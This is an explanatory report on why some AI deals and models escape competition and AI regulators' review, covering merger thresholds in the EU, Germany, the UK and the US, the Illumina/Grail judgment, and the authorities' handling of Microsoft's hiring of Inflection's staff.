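# AI deals and models that no regulator could review: gaps in jurisdiction and proposed remedies

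## What gives an authority the right to review a deal or an AI model

Merger control is the part of competition law under which public authorities examine company takeovers and, where these would harm competition, can block them or allow them on conditions. More than a hundred jurisdictions have such a system. Laws on advanced AI are much newer. The European Union, California and New York have each adopted one since 2024, and these laws place duties on the companies that develop the most capable models. A competition authority or AI regulator can examine a deal, company or AI system only if the law recognises a connection between it and the authority's territory. Competition lawyers call this connection nexus.

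Nexus is easy to establish for most companies, because a business that matters in a country usually sells a good deal there, and most merger laws count sales. But an AI start-up with a few dozen researchers may earn almost nothing and still be worth a billion dollars to a larger rival that wants its researchers, its model or one fewer competitor. A developer may also keep its strongest model only for its own use. In either case, the usual measures of nexus can be near zero in every country, however important the deal or model is.

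### Why the law requires a connection

States make law for their own territory, and most accept that a state may also act against foreign conduct that has substantial effects inside its borders. The leading European merger case on this point is Gencor. In 1996 the European Commission, the EU's executive and merger authority, prohibited Gencor of South Africa and Lonrho of the UK from combining their platinum mines in South Africa, although the South African competition authority had not objected. An EU court upheld the decision in 1999, ruling that the deal would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in Europe. An authority with jurisdiction can fine a firm that has local customers, offices or bank accounts, but it can do little to enforce its orders against a firm that has none of these.

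Competition authorities have also agreed to limit which deals they review. The International Competition Network, the forum in which they settle common practice, published *Recommended Practices for Merger Notification Procedures* (2016). In comments from 2002, its working group wrote that states are sovereign in applying their merger laws but should assert jurisdiction only over deals with an appropriate nexus. The network later tightened the wording and, according to Competition Policy International (2017), now defines a "material nexus" as a "significant and direct economic connection to the jurisdiction". It normally expects at least two parties to a deal to have significant local sales or assets. A country that counts only the acquired company's activities should set its threshold "at a substantially higher level".

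The preference for requiring local sales from two parties is a major reason AI deals escape review. A large technology company has sales everywhere, so if the buyer's turnover were enough, nearly every authority in the world could review nearly every purchase it made, even that of a payroll firm on another continent. Requiring a second party with local sales excludes those deals, but by design it also excludes the purchase of a start-up without revenue.

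Cost is the second reason. The OECD secretariat's *Local Nexus and Jurisdictional Thresholds in Merger Control* (2016) points to the growing number of merger regimes and the limited resources of authorities, and concludes that each authority should review only mergers with an impact on its own jurisdiction. For companies, the fees alone for a US filing range from $35,000 to $2.46 million, depending on the size of the deal. Germany's economics ministry expected a moderate rise in the thresholds to remove about 120 filings a year, or 13 to 14 percent, which implies a total of roughly 900. The Federal Cartel Office, Germany's competition authority, examines only a handful of these in depth.

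The third reason is certainty. Companies need to know before they sign whether they must notify a deal, because in the EU, Germany and the US they may not complete a notifiable deal until the authority clears it or the waiting period runs out. The US penalty for a violation was $53,088 a day in January 2026, according to the law firm Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026*. For the same reason, the International Competition Network recommends thresholds based on sales or assets instead of market share, and the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC 2024) wants every country to require that the target have significant local turnover. Any company can look up last year's sales, but its market share depends on how the market is defined, and the company and the authority may define it differently. Fixed thresholds provide this certainty, but a deal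 can fall on the wrong side of one for reasons unconnected with its importance.

### The merger tests and their figures

In the EU, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), known as the Merger Regulation, governs concentrations, meaning mergers and lasting changes of control over a business. A buyer can gain control through shares, assets, a contract or any other means that gives it the possibility of decisive influence.

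A concentration goes to the Commission if it meets either of two turnover tests in Article 1. Under the main test, the parties together must have worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million in the EU. The alternative test is for deals spread over several countries, and all four of its conditions must hold:

- the parties' combined worldwide turnover exceeds €2.5 billion;
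- their combined turnover exceeds €100 million in each of at least three member states;
- in each of those three states, at least two of the parties have more than €25 million each;
- at least two of the parties have more than €100 million each across the EU.

A deal fails both tests if every party earns more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state, since that country can handle it alone. The location of the companies' headquarters and the price of the deal are irrelevant.

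Article 5 defines turnover as sales of products and services in the preceding financial year, after deducting rebates and sales taxes and excluding sales between companies of the same group. The buyer's turnover includes that of its whole group. Sales are counted in the place where the customer is. Under these rules, an AI company gets no turnover from a free chatbot, even one with millions of users, or from a model it uses only in-house. Sales of a product launched this spring will not appear until next year's figures.

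In principle, member states review deals below the Article 1 thresholds under their own laws. But the companies can ask the Commission to review a deal that at least three member states could examine, and a member state can refer a deal to the Commission under Article 22.

Germany has two tests of its own, and the law firm Noerr's *12th Amendment to the German Competition Act* (2026) gives their current figures. Under the turnover test, the parties must have combined worldwide turnover above €500 million, one must have more than €50 million in Germany, and another must have more than €17.5 million there. The second test, the transaction-value threshold, dates from 2017. It keeps the first two figures, but instead of the third it requires a price above €400 million and a target that already has substantial activity in Germany. The legislature wanted to reach what competition lawyers call killer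 acquisitions, in which a strong incumbent buys a young company before it becomes a rival. A government bill sent to parliament in August 2026 would extend this test to targets likely to become active in Germany.

In the UK, notification is voluntary, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may open an investigation on its own initiative until four months after the completed deal becomes public. It has jurisdiction if the deal meets any one of three main tests, whose current thresholds have applied since 1 January 2025. The turnover test requires the target to have UK turnover above £100 million. The share of supply test requires the deal to create or increase a share of at least 25 percent in the supply or purchase of some category of goods or services in the UK, and at least one party to have UK turnover above £10 million. The CMA has a lot of discretion in choosing the category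 because it need not be a market in the economic sense.

The 2025 changes added a third UK test, often called the hybrid test. One party, in practice the buyer, must already have a share of supply of at least 33 percent and UK turnover above £350 million. The other needs only some link to the UK, such as being a UK company, operating partly there or supplying goods or services to UK customers. The deal need not increase either party's share. The test departs from, or at least stretches, the International Competition Network's two-party preference, because the target's local activity can be tiny.

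In the US, the duty to notify a deal depends first on its price. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice of larger acquisitions of shares or assets, then wait before closing. The Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) set the figures that have applied since 17 February 2026. The parties need not file for a deal below $133.9 million. Between that and $535.5 million, they must file only if the companies are large enough, which broadly means sales or assets of $267.8 million on one side and $26.8 million on the other. A start-up that has just raised money can sometimes reach the lower figure with the cash it holds. Above $535.5 million, the size of the companies no longer matters, according to Mondaq's *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds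 and Filing Fees* (2026).

The US agency revises these amounts every year in line with national output. The $133.9 million figure began as $50 million. European thresholds don't adjust automatically. Changing the EU's alternative test takes a qualified majority of member states in the Council, and the German bill would not introduce automatic adjustment either, according to CMS's *12th Amendment to the German Act against Restraints of Competition* (2026), a law firm's summary.

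Referrals aside, the German and EU authorities can use their merger powers only on deals that meet the thresholds. In the US, the thresholds determine only which deals must be notified, and the agencies can sue to stop or undo a deal of any size if it may substantially lessen competition, whether or not anybody filed. The CMA can also act without a filing, provided the deal meets one of its tests.

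### The triggers in AI and data law

AI and data laws use different triggers. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies mainly when a provider places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems if the system's output is used in the EU. The EU's data protection regulation, in force since 2018, covers companies with an establishment in the EU, meaning a stable presence such as an office or subsidiary, and foreign companies that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Other triggers depend on the size of the developer or the computing power used to train the model. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and it imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more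 than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Training compute is an attractive trigger because a developer can use that much before selling anything.

### Four reasons a deal or a model goes unreviewed

A deal or a model can escape review because of its legal form, its size or its lack of local activity, or because an authority that had the power to review it did not act. A remedy for one of these causes often does nothing for another.

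An authority considers a deal's figures only if the law covers that type of transaction. EU merger law requires a lasting change of control. UK law requires only material influence over another company's policy, which is a much lower bar, and German law has a similar concept. A minority investment or a technology licence may therefore count as a merger in one jurisdiction but not in another. AI laws that apply when a model is placed on the market have a similar gap when a developer never offers the model to anyone.

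Size and local activity are harder to separate, because one turnover figure often measures both. The test is whether the company would meet the threshold if all its worldwide sales had been made in the authority's territory. If it would, the obstacle is local activity, and if not, the obstacle is size. A chip designer with €3 billion of sales in Asia and none in Europe lacks local activity in Europe. A laboratory with €3 million of worldwide sales is too small wherever its customers are. For AI models, training compute and developer revenue measure size, while users, offices and the use of output in a territory measure local activity.

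An authority may fail to act on a deal for two reasons that look the same from outside. It may not have learned of the deal in time because nobody had a duty to notify it, or it may have known and decided not to open a case or not to complete one. A duty to notify would address the first problem, but no change to a threshold can compel an authority to use a power it already has.

### One invented deal before four authorities

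A hypothetical start-up that builds AI models has its headquarters in San Francisco and had worldwide revenue of €8 million last year, with €6 million from customers in the US, €0.5 million from Germany, €1.2 million from the rest of the EU and €0.3 million from the UK. A technology company with revenue of €200 billion, including tens of billions in the EU and several billion each in Germany and the UK, buys all the start-up's shares for €1 billion, or 125 times the start-up's annual revenue. The buyer meets every condition that a single large party can meet, so whether an authority can review the deal depends on the target and the price.

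| Test | What the deal needs | What the deal has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, main test | Target: over €250m in the EU | €1.7m | Fails |
| EU, alternative test | Target: over €100m in the EU and over €25m in each of three member states | €1.7m in all | Fails |
| Germany, turnover | Target: over €17.5m in Germany | €0.5m | Fails |
| Germany, transaction value | Price over €400m, and substantial activity in Germany | €1bn; €0.5m of sales | Price passes, activity doubtful |
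| UK, turnover | Target: over £100m in the UK | Under £0.3m | Fails |
| UK, share of supply | Share of 25% or more, with an increase | Depends on the category | Possible |
| UK, hybrid | Buyer: 33% share and over £350m in the UK. Target: a UK link | Buyer probably; target yes | Probably passes |
| US, size of transaction | Price over $535.5m | Over $1bn | Must notify |

The deal is too small to meet the EU turnover thresholds. Even if all of the start-up's €8 million revenue came from EU customers, it would need more than twelve times as much to reach the lowest EU-wide threshold for a second party. The deal also fails the German turnover test, since €8 million is less than half of the required €17.5 million.

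The price easily exceeds the German transaction-value threshold, so the right to review the deal depends on whether the start-up has substantial activity in Germany. Half a million euros of ordinary software sales would probably not be enough. But the Federal Cartel Office also considers factors such as user numbers and research sites, so a free version of the product with a few hundred thousand German users, or a laboratory in Munich, could change the answer. The buyer's lawyers would have to judge whether the activity is substantial, and turnover tests are meant to avoid this kind of uncertainty.

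In the UK, the hybrid test probably gives the CMA jurisdiction. The start-up has UK customers, and the buyer needs a 33 percent share of supply in some category, such as cloud computing or search advertising. The ordinary share of supply test could also work if both companies sell in a category that the CMA can plausibly describe, because a small increase in their combined share is enough. But the companies don't have to notify the CMA. If it decides that the deal doesn't merit an investigation, or doesn't notice the deal within four months of the announcement that it has completed, the deal goes unreviewed.

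Washington is the only capital of the four where the parties must file. The filing fee depends on the exchange rate and is $275,000 at $1.17 to the euro but $440,000 at $1.18. The duty to file also depends on where the start-up is based, because US rules exempt most purchases of a foreign company's shares unless that company has more than $133.9 million in US assets or in US sales. If the same start-up were in Paris, with the same customers and the same price, the parties would not have to file in Washington. The American agencies could still sue under the general merger law, but they would have to learn of the deal some other way.

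The discussion so far covers a buyer that acquires the start-up's shares. If the buyer instead pays the same €1 billion to license the start-up's technology and then hires most of its staff, each authority must first decide whether the deal is a merger. The figures in the table apply only if it is.

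## Illumina and Grail: the court ruling that limited referrals to the European Commission

The rule that later determined what the European Commission could do about small AI deals came from Illumina's purchase of Grail. In September 2020 Illumina, a US maker of gene-sequencing systems, agreed to buy Grail, a US company that was developing blood tests for the early detection of cancer. Illumina had founded Grail, spun it off in 2016 and still owned 14.5 percent. The price was $7.1 billion, according to Foo of Reuters. Grail had no turnover in the EU or anywhere else, so the deal did not meet either of the EU's turnover tests or any member state's thresholds, and the companies did not notify any authority in Europe. The Commission still reviewed the deal under Article 22 of the Merger Regulation and prohibited it.

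### A clause written for the Netherlands

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, traced the history of Article 22 in the judgment that ended the case, *Arrêt de la Cour (grande chambre)* (2024). When the member states were negotiating the first EU merger regulation, adopted in 1989, the Netherlands had no merger control. It wanted the Commission to have the power to examine deals that harmed competition there, as long as they also affected trade between member states. The others agreed, and the provision became known as the Dutch clause.

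Most countries then passed merger laws, and by 2001 only Luxembourg lacked one. A 1997 amendment gave the clause a second use by letting states that could each review the same deal refer it to the Commission, which spared the companies parallel procedures. The current regulation, from 2004, strengthened that purpose.

Article 22 sets four conditions. The request must come from one or more member states. The deal must be a concentration that falls below the EU thresholds. It must affect trade between member states, and it must threaten to significantly affect competition within the territory of the state or states that ask. The companies cannot make the request, although the Commission can invite one. The procedure then runs as follows:

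1. A member state has 15 working days to send its request. The period starts when the companies notify the deal or, if they have no duty to notify, when the deal becomes known to that state.
2. The Commission informs the companies and the other member states, which have 15 working days to join. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein may join a request but not start one. If the companies have not yet completed the deal when the Commission informs them, they must now wait.
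3. The Commission has another 10 working days to decide whether to take the case. If it does nothing, the law treats it as having accepted.
4. Once it accepts, the Commission reviews the deal with nearly all its usual powers, including the power to prohibit it. The states that asked may no longer apply their own competition law to the deal, but the rest may.

### The change of policy in 2021

For years the Commission discouraged member states from referring deals they could not review themselves, because in its experience such deals seldom had much effect on the EU market. It reversed this practice in March 2021. Its *Commission Guidance on the application of the referral mechanism* (2021) explains that more and more deals involved companies with little or no turnover that were, or might become, significant competitors. Digital services often build up users or data before they seek revenue,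 and a drug developer may do years of research before it has anything to sell. An evaluation by Commission staff had found that neither the Commission nor the member states had reviewed some cross-border deals with a potentially significant effect, especially in these two sectors.

From then on, the Commission would encourage and accept referrals even if the referring state had no jurisdiction under its own merger law. Under the guidance, a case is suitable if a company's turnover does not reflect its actual or future competitive potential. Examples include start-ups that have yet to develop a business model with significant revenue, important innovators, companies with valuable data or intellectual property, and suppliers of key inputs to other industries. The Commission might also consider whether the price was particularly high compared with the target's turnover. Most AI laboratories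 would fit several of these descriptions.

The new policy created no duty to notify, which the Commission presented as an advantage because companies with harmless deals would have nothing to file. Without a filing, however, companies had no clear date after which a deal was safe from referral. A member state's 15 working days to request a referral began only once it had enough information for a preliminary assessment, and it could make the request after the deal closed. The Commission said it would generally consider more than six months after closing too late, but reserved the right to make exceptions. Companies could voluntarily describe their plans to the Commission and might receive an early indication that it was not interested.

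The guidance treated two of the conditions, the effect on trade and the threat to competition, as sufficient nexus with the EU and the referring state. Unlike a test based on sales, this covered companies that had not sold anything yet, but it depended on a forecast that the companies and the authority could disagree about.

### Four years of litigation

Illumina signed the Grail agreement on 20 September 2020, while the Commission's old practice was still in place. Nine days earlier, Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's head of competition policy, had announced the plan to change it in a speech. The Commission received a complaint about the deal on 7 December. On 19 February 2021, more than a month before it published the guidance, it wrote to the member states inviting them to refer the deal. France did so on 9 March, and Belgium, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway joined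 by the end of the month. The Commission accepted all six requests on 19 April, which the law firm Milbank notes was less than three weeks after the new policy had appeared in print.

Illumina sued within days. On 18 August 2021, while the Commission was still reviewing the deal, it bought the rest of Grail. It told the court that it was holding Grail separate to avoid exercising control. The Commission regarded the purchase as a breach of the duty to wait, and in 2023 it fined Illumina €432 million.

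The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, sided with the Commission on 13 July 2022. It read "any concentration" in Article 22 literally, so a state could refer a deal regardless of what its own merger law covered. It saw the article as a corrective for deals that have cross-border effects but fall below turnover thresholds. It also rejected Illumina's complaint that France had asked too late, holding that the 15 working days had started with the Commission's letter of 19 February, not the companies' press release of 21 September. The judges found that the Commission had taken unreasonably long to send the letter, but held that this alone did not prove a breach of the companies' rights of defence.

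On 6 September 2022 the Commission prohibited the merger. Its main concern was that Illumina could hold back Grail's rivals, because they depended on its sequencing technology. In 2023 both the Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Illumina to give up Grail, and in June 2024 Illumina spun it off as an independent public company, keeping 14.5 percent. On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment and annulled the Commission's decisions to take the case. The fine lost its legal basis and was no longer payable, as Illumina (2024) announced the same day.

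### What the two sides argued

The Commission argued first that the wording of Article 22 was clear enough to settle the question, because it refers to any concentration without mentioning national jurisdiction. It also relied on the regulation's preamble, which calls for effective control of all concentrations according to their effect on competition and describes the referral rules as an effective corrective mechanism. The Commission reasoned that fixed turnover thresholds cannot achieve such control by themselves, so another mechanism was needed to catch the deals they miss. Finally, it argued that Article 22 gives member states a right under EU law in addition to their national rules, so the limits of a state's merger law could not limit its right to refer. France, the Netherlands and the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which supervises Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, supported the Commission.

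Illumina and Grail replied that the Commission was changing its own jurisdiction without going through the legislature. They said companies would face possible review of deals that met no threshold anywhere, on criteria that nobody could check in advance. Grail also asked why, if the legislature had wanted the Commission to examine every potentially harmful deal, it had made this depend on a member state choosing to ask instead of giving the Commission the power directly.

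### The reasoning of the Court of Justice

The court accepted that Article 22 does not expressly require the referring state to have jurisdiction. But it found the wording too brief and general to settle the dispute, and held that judges may look at the history, context and purpose of a provision even when its text seems clear.

The legislative history supported the companies' case. Documents behind the 1989 regulation show that its drafters knew some harmful deals would escape Commission review whatever thresholds they chose, but none presents the Dutch clause as the remedy. The court found only the two purposes already described, helping states without merger control and sparing companies multiple reviews.

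The way Article 22 works supported the same conclusion. When a state with a merger law refers a deal, the Commission takes the place of that state's authority, which presupposes that the authority had a case to hand over. The preamble says that other member states which are "also competent" may join a request, and "also" makes sense only if the first state is competent too. The General Court had relied partly on the rule that the deadline can run from the moment a deal becomes known to a state, which seems to cover deals that nobody has to notify. The Court of Justice explained more simply that the rule served states with no merger law and the UK, then a member state, where notification is voluntary.

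The court read the phrase "corrective mechanism" in the preamble as referring to which authority should handle a case. The drafters added it in 2004 because companies had to notify the same deal in several countries. It did not give the Commission power over deals that no authority in Europe could review.

Much of the court's remaining reasoning concerned legal certainty. Thresholds are "an important guarantee of foreseeability and legal certainty", according to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024). Companies must be able to tell easily whether a deal needs review, by which authority, and when they can expect a decision. The Commission had suggested that worried companies could informally notify every national authority. With 27 member states and three associated countries, that could mean 30 notifications for a deal that met no threshold in any of them,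 which the court considered incompatible with an efficient system.

The last argument concerned the division of powers between the EU institutions. The regulation already contains a simplified procedure for revising its thresholds, so the Commission could not extend its jurisdiction by reinterpreting Article 22. If turnover thresholds proved inadequate, only the EU legislature could revise them or create a safeguard allowing the Commission to review a particular deal. Member states could also lower their own turnover thresholds.

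The court did not deny the gap that the Commission described. It said that a system based mainly on turnover cannot, by definition, cover every problematic deal, and that legislators should close the gap. This is persuasive as constitutional law but less satisfying as practical advice. A country can lower its turnover threshold for the target as far as it likes and still fail to cover Grail, which had no turnover. The simplified procedure for revising the EU thresholds has not helped either. It called for a report to the Council by July 2009, but the thresholds have not changed since 2004. Of the court's suggestions, only the safeguard would cover a company like Grail.

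### What a member state can still refer

The ruling left Article 22 itself intact, including the deadlines, the conditions and the Commission's right to invite requests. A member state may still refer a deal that its own law lets it review. Whether a state can refer a deal below the EU thresholds now depends first on its national law:

| The referring state's law | Can it refer the deal? |
|---|---|
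| No merger control at all | Yes |
| Merger control, and the deal meets the national thresholds | Yes |
| Merger control, but the authority has no power to review this deal | No |
| Merger control, and the authority can call in this below-threshold deal | The court did not say |

In each case the deal must also affect trade between member states and threaten competition in the referring state. Vestager said on the day of the ruling that the Commission would keep accepting referrals from states with jurisdiction under their national rules, according to TipRanks' *EU says Court of Justice judgment annuls decision to probe Illumina deal*. The Commission almost immediately began encouraging states to adopt call-in powers and to refer deals on that basis (the fourth row of the table). Nvidia has challenged this practice in court over its purchase of the AI start-up Run:ai.

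National authorities can also challenge a below-threshold merger without relying on the Commission's merger powers. In its 2023 Towercast judgment, the Court of Justice held that they may examine such a merger as an abuse of a dominant position, which Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits, and the 2024 judgment confirmed this. The law firm Weil cites the Belgian authority's investigation of the telecoms company Proximus over its purchase of a smaller rival, EDPnet. But the buyer must already dominate a market, so this route is poorly suited to a company that is entering a new market by acquisition.

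The Commission withdrew the 2021 guidance and several of its decisions in the Illumina case. Seven national authorities also withdrew their requests for a review of Microsoft's deal with the AI start-up Inflection.

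## Microsoft and Inflection: one takeover before three authorities

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the three founders of the AI start-up Inflection. It also took on most of the staff and a licence to Inflection's technology, but did not buy the company. Inflection was two years old and built its own language models and a free chatbot called Pi, which it promoted as a companion with emotional intelligence. The European Commission, Germany's Federal Cartel Office and the UK's CMA each concluded that the hiring and the licence together were a merger. Only the CMA went on to examine the effect on competition, and it found no problem.

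### What Microsoft got and what Inflection kept

In the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the fullest public account of the deal, the authority described five arrangements:

- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff, and nearly all of them accepted. Suleyman became head of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist.
- Inflection gave Microsoft a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property.
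- In return for a separate payment, Inflection and its shareholders waived any legal claims over the hiring.
- Microsoft increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and lifted restrictions on how the start-up could spend the money.
- A group of the departed employees would give Inflection technical support for a transition period.

Microsoft also acquired access to computing clusters. The CMA removed the sums from its published decision, but press reports put the licence fee at $650 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Probes Microsoft's Deal With AI Firm Inflection, WSJ Says*, 2024).

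Inflection remained an independent company and still owned its models and Pi. It appointed a new chief executive on the day of the announcement and turned to selling AI to businesses, including through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In August 2024 it limited how many messages people could send Pi for free, to save computing power, and let them export their data, which could make it easier to move to another chatbot.

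Microsoft told the CMA that it had never wanted all of Inflection because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and didn't need another one, Pi's users or an extra brand. This is a plausible commercial reason for the deal's structure, but it doesn't rule out that Microsoft also wanted to avoid merger review.

### When hiring people amounts to buying a business

Under UK law a merger takes place when two enterprises cease to be distinct, and an enterprise can be a whole business or only some of its activities. The UK Supreme Court explained how an enterprise differs from "bare assets" in a 2015 case about the defunct ferry company SeaFrance. A company that buys equipment and recruits people separately on the open market has acquired only bare assets. A buyer acquires an enterprise if the combination is worth more than the parts because an earlier business had already used them together. The CMA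 also considers whether the old activity continues to some degree under the new owner. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA had never before considered this kind of hiring deal.

Microsoft argued that it had acquired bare assets. Each employee it hired had resigned from Inflection and accepted an individual offer that did not depend on anyone else's acceptance, and some people stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere. Microsoft said it had taken the licence only so that its new staff could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit, and that Inflection could still sell its technology to anybody. It also claimed that Inflection's consumer and business products formed a single business, which had not continued at Microsoft, where the new employees worked on Copilot.

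The CMA answered that part of a business is enough, and that the development of AI products for consumers had moved to Microsoft. Models and chatbots quickly become obsolete unless skilled people keep improving them, so the team is the core of any company that makes them. Inflection's team brought established projects, priorities and ways of working, which Microsoft could not have got by recruiting equally good engineers one at a time.

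The CMA did not think the individual offers changed this, because the waiver was a condition of making them. It also noted that the new staff at Inflection needed help from the people who had left. It considered the team and its know-how enough alone to make up an enterprise. The licence reinforced that conclusion, and the CMA did not need to rely on the computing clusters.

This is a broad view of what a merger is. Ronan Scanlan, a lawyer at Steptoe (2024), warned that a vast number of companies might now have to assess whether their hiring could count as a merger. This case was unusual because nearly an entire company moved to one employer at once, and Microsoft paid Inflection to waive its claims, which employers don't normally do when they poach a few engineers. But the CMA did not make such a payment a requirement for a merger, so a company that hires most of a ten-person laboratory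 without such a payment cannot be sure that merger law doesn't apply.

The Commission had a harder case to make because, under its 2008 guidance, a licence by itself counts as a lasting change of control only if it is exclusive and transfers an activity that generates turnover. Inflection's licence was not exclusive, and Pi was free. The Commission therefore relied on the deal as a whole. In a statement of 18 September 2024, it concluded that the deal included all the assets needed to transfer Inflection's position in foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and chatbots to Microsoft (European Commission, 2024). It also pointed to Inflection's announcement, made on the same day as Microsoft's, that the start-up would move into a different activity. The Commission treated this change as evidence that the old business had gone to Microsoft, whereas Microsoft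 had cited Inflection's continuing business as evidence that the start-up still controlled its own future.

The Federal Cartel Office (Bundeskartellamt) examined Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and with Inflection's shareholders. Its press release *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) described the result as a de facto takeover.

All three authorities therefore agreed that hiring a team and obtaining a licence can amount to a merger. But none of their cases ended in action against Microsoft, so the company had little reason to challenge that view in court. When the EU procedure ended, Microsoft welcomed the news and said it remained confident that hiring talent promotes competition, according to ThePrint.

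### One chatbot, three tests of size and local activity

The deal was too small for the European Commission to review without a referral. Microsoft told the CMA it believed that Inflection had not yet earned money from its products, so the deal was far below the EU thresholds. The companies did not notify it in any member state either. In July 2024 the Commission decided, using information from both companies, that the deal met all the conditions for an Article 22 referral, including a threat to competition in the states concerned. It invited member states to refer the deal, and seven did.

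The Commission had until 19 September to respond to their requests. After the Court of Justice limited such referrals in its Illumina ruling on 3 September, all seven withdrew, and the Commission took no decision.

The Dutch competition authority, the ACM, was one of those that withdrew a request. It explained in *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft* that the deal did not meet the Dutch turnover thresholds and that it had no power to review smaller deals. The deal's unusual structure made no difference, because even if Microsoft had bought all of Inflection's shares, Inflection's turnover would have been too low for the ACM or the Commission to review the purchase.

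The deal met Germany's transaction-value threshold because the Federal Cartel Office found that Microsoft had paid more than €400 million. But the law also required Inflection to have substantial operations in Germany at the time of the takeover. The office decided that Pi had too few German users and closed the case on 29 November 2024. It gave no figure in its announcement, so companies with free products learned little about how many German users would be enough.

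The CMA could act because its share of supply test sets no minimum turnover for the target. Inflection's UK turnover was below the threshold, then £70 million. The CMA instead chose chatbots as the category and measured each company's share by UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Inflection's Pi and Microsoft's Copilot each had less than 5 percent, which left them well below the required 25 percent.

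The CMA reached the 25 percent share-of-supply threshold by counting ChatGPT, which had 60 to 70 percent of the visits, as Microsoft's. It reasoned that Microsoft's investment in ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, had given it material influence over that company's policy since 2019. Pi's visits supplied the necessary increase in share. In March 2025, the CMA ended its separate *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), finding that the partnership did not qualify for investigation. The two positions are compatible because influence that Microsoft had held for years can count towards its share of supply without being a new merger.

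Microsoft objected to the data, which left out visits through mobile apps and covered only 14 chatbots that Microsoft had selected at short notice. It also argued that employees have no share of supply, and that Pi and its users had stayed with Inflection. The CMA accepted that the data were imperfect but considered them a reasonable measure for this purpose, since the law gives it wide discretion over the category and the method. It measured Pi's share just before the deal because that best reflected the strength of the business Microsoft had acquired.

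The CMA could probably establish jurisdiction today without relying on ChatGPT. Under the hybrid test, in force since January 2025, Microsoft's share of another product, such as PC operating systems, could meet the share requirement, and Pi's British users would probably give Inflection the necessary link to the UK.

The CMA also had to move quickly, because its four-month deadline for referring the completed merger for an in-depth investigation would have fallen in mid-July. Its merger intelligence staff spotted the deal without a notification, and its first request for information to Microsoft was dated 22 March, three days after the announcement. By the time the formal investigation began on 16 July, the CMA had extended the deadline to 20 September, partly by agreement and partly because the companies had failed to comply with its requests for information.

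### Why the CMA saw no harm

The CMA examined two markets, consumer chatbots and foundation models, and treated both as global. In each, it asked whether the deal had removed a rival that put competitive pressure on Microsoft and others. Under its guidelines, a merger can also harm competition by ending a company's efforts to develop future products, so the CMA did not need to show that Inflection's would have succeeded.

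There was little evidence that Pi was a strong competitor. It ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots, far behind the ninth, and its visits barely grew between January and April 2024, while those of many rivals grew quickly. Its underlying model performed about as well as many competitors' models on standard benchmarks, but the CMA found little sign that other companies reacted to it. Microsoft's internal documents seldom mentioned Inflection, although they regularly compared Microsoft's products with those of other rivals.

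Inflection considered itself a leader in emotional intelligence, a quality that nobody could measure objectively. Most of the competitors that the CMA asked had no opinion on how emotionally intelligent its chatbot Pi was, and several were not familiar with the company. Some expected emotional intelligence to become more important, but rivals named ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among the chatbots that already had it. Inflection had hardly begun to sell its models to businesses, and a potential customer could not name anything that made Inflection stand out.

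The CMA accepted that Inflection's engineers and managers were an advantage, but concluded that the company was unlikely to become a close competitor to Microsoft, partly because it would have had difficulty carrying out its plans. The CMA removed much of its evidence on these difficulties from the published decision as confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how serious they were.

Inflection hardly competed with Microsoft, but Microsoft paid hundreds of millions of dollars for people who could improve Copilot. Their value to Microsoft did not depend on how many people used Pi. Both of the CMA's theories of harm concerned the loss of Inflection as a competitor. The CMA did not separately analyse whether the team would make Microsoft harder to compete with.

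### The inquiries in the United States and Brazil

The structure of the deal mattered more in the US. An ordinary $650 million takeover of Inflection would normally have required a filing, because in 2024 the duty to notify applied to deals above $478 million regardless of the size of the companies. But that duty does not usually cover job offers or a non-exclusive licence.

In June 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether Microsoft and Inflection had structured their deal to avoid scrutiny. The agency had sent both companies subpoenas for documents covering the previous two years, according to Neowin's *The FTC has reportedly started an antitrust probe of Microsoft's deal*. By July it was also asking about Amazon's deal with another AI start-up, Adept (Fortune, 2024). The agency could still challenge the Microsoft deal without a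 filing, but it had no waiting period in which to investigate, and the reports of its inquiry came more than two months after Microsoft had announced the hiring.

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, opened an inquiry in August 2024 after the CMA published information about the deal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense opened investigation into Microsoft/Inflection transaction*. It was one of four inquiries into deals between large technology companies and AI start-ups. The companies' turnover was below Brazil's notification thresholds, but the law also lets CADE require notification of deals below them. On 13 May 2026 its tribunal unanimously used this power and gave Microsoft and Inflection 30 days to notify, according to the session's minutes, *Ata da 265ª Sessão Ordinária de Julgamento* (2026).

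José Levi, the tribunal member responsible for the case, reasoned much as the European authorities had that an AI start-up's main assets are often its intellectual property and skilled staff, so a deal that transfers both follows the economic logic of an ordinary acquisition. According to CADE, he added that domestic turnover may not properly reflect a digital company's importance. On the same day, the tribunal dropped a case about Google's similarly structured deal with the start-up Character.AI. It considered, among other things, how much time had passed and whether a review after the event would still be proportionate or useful.

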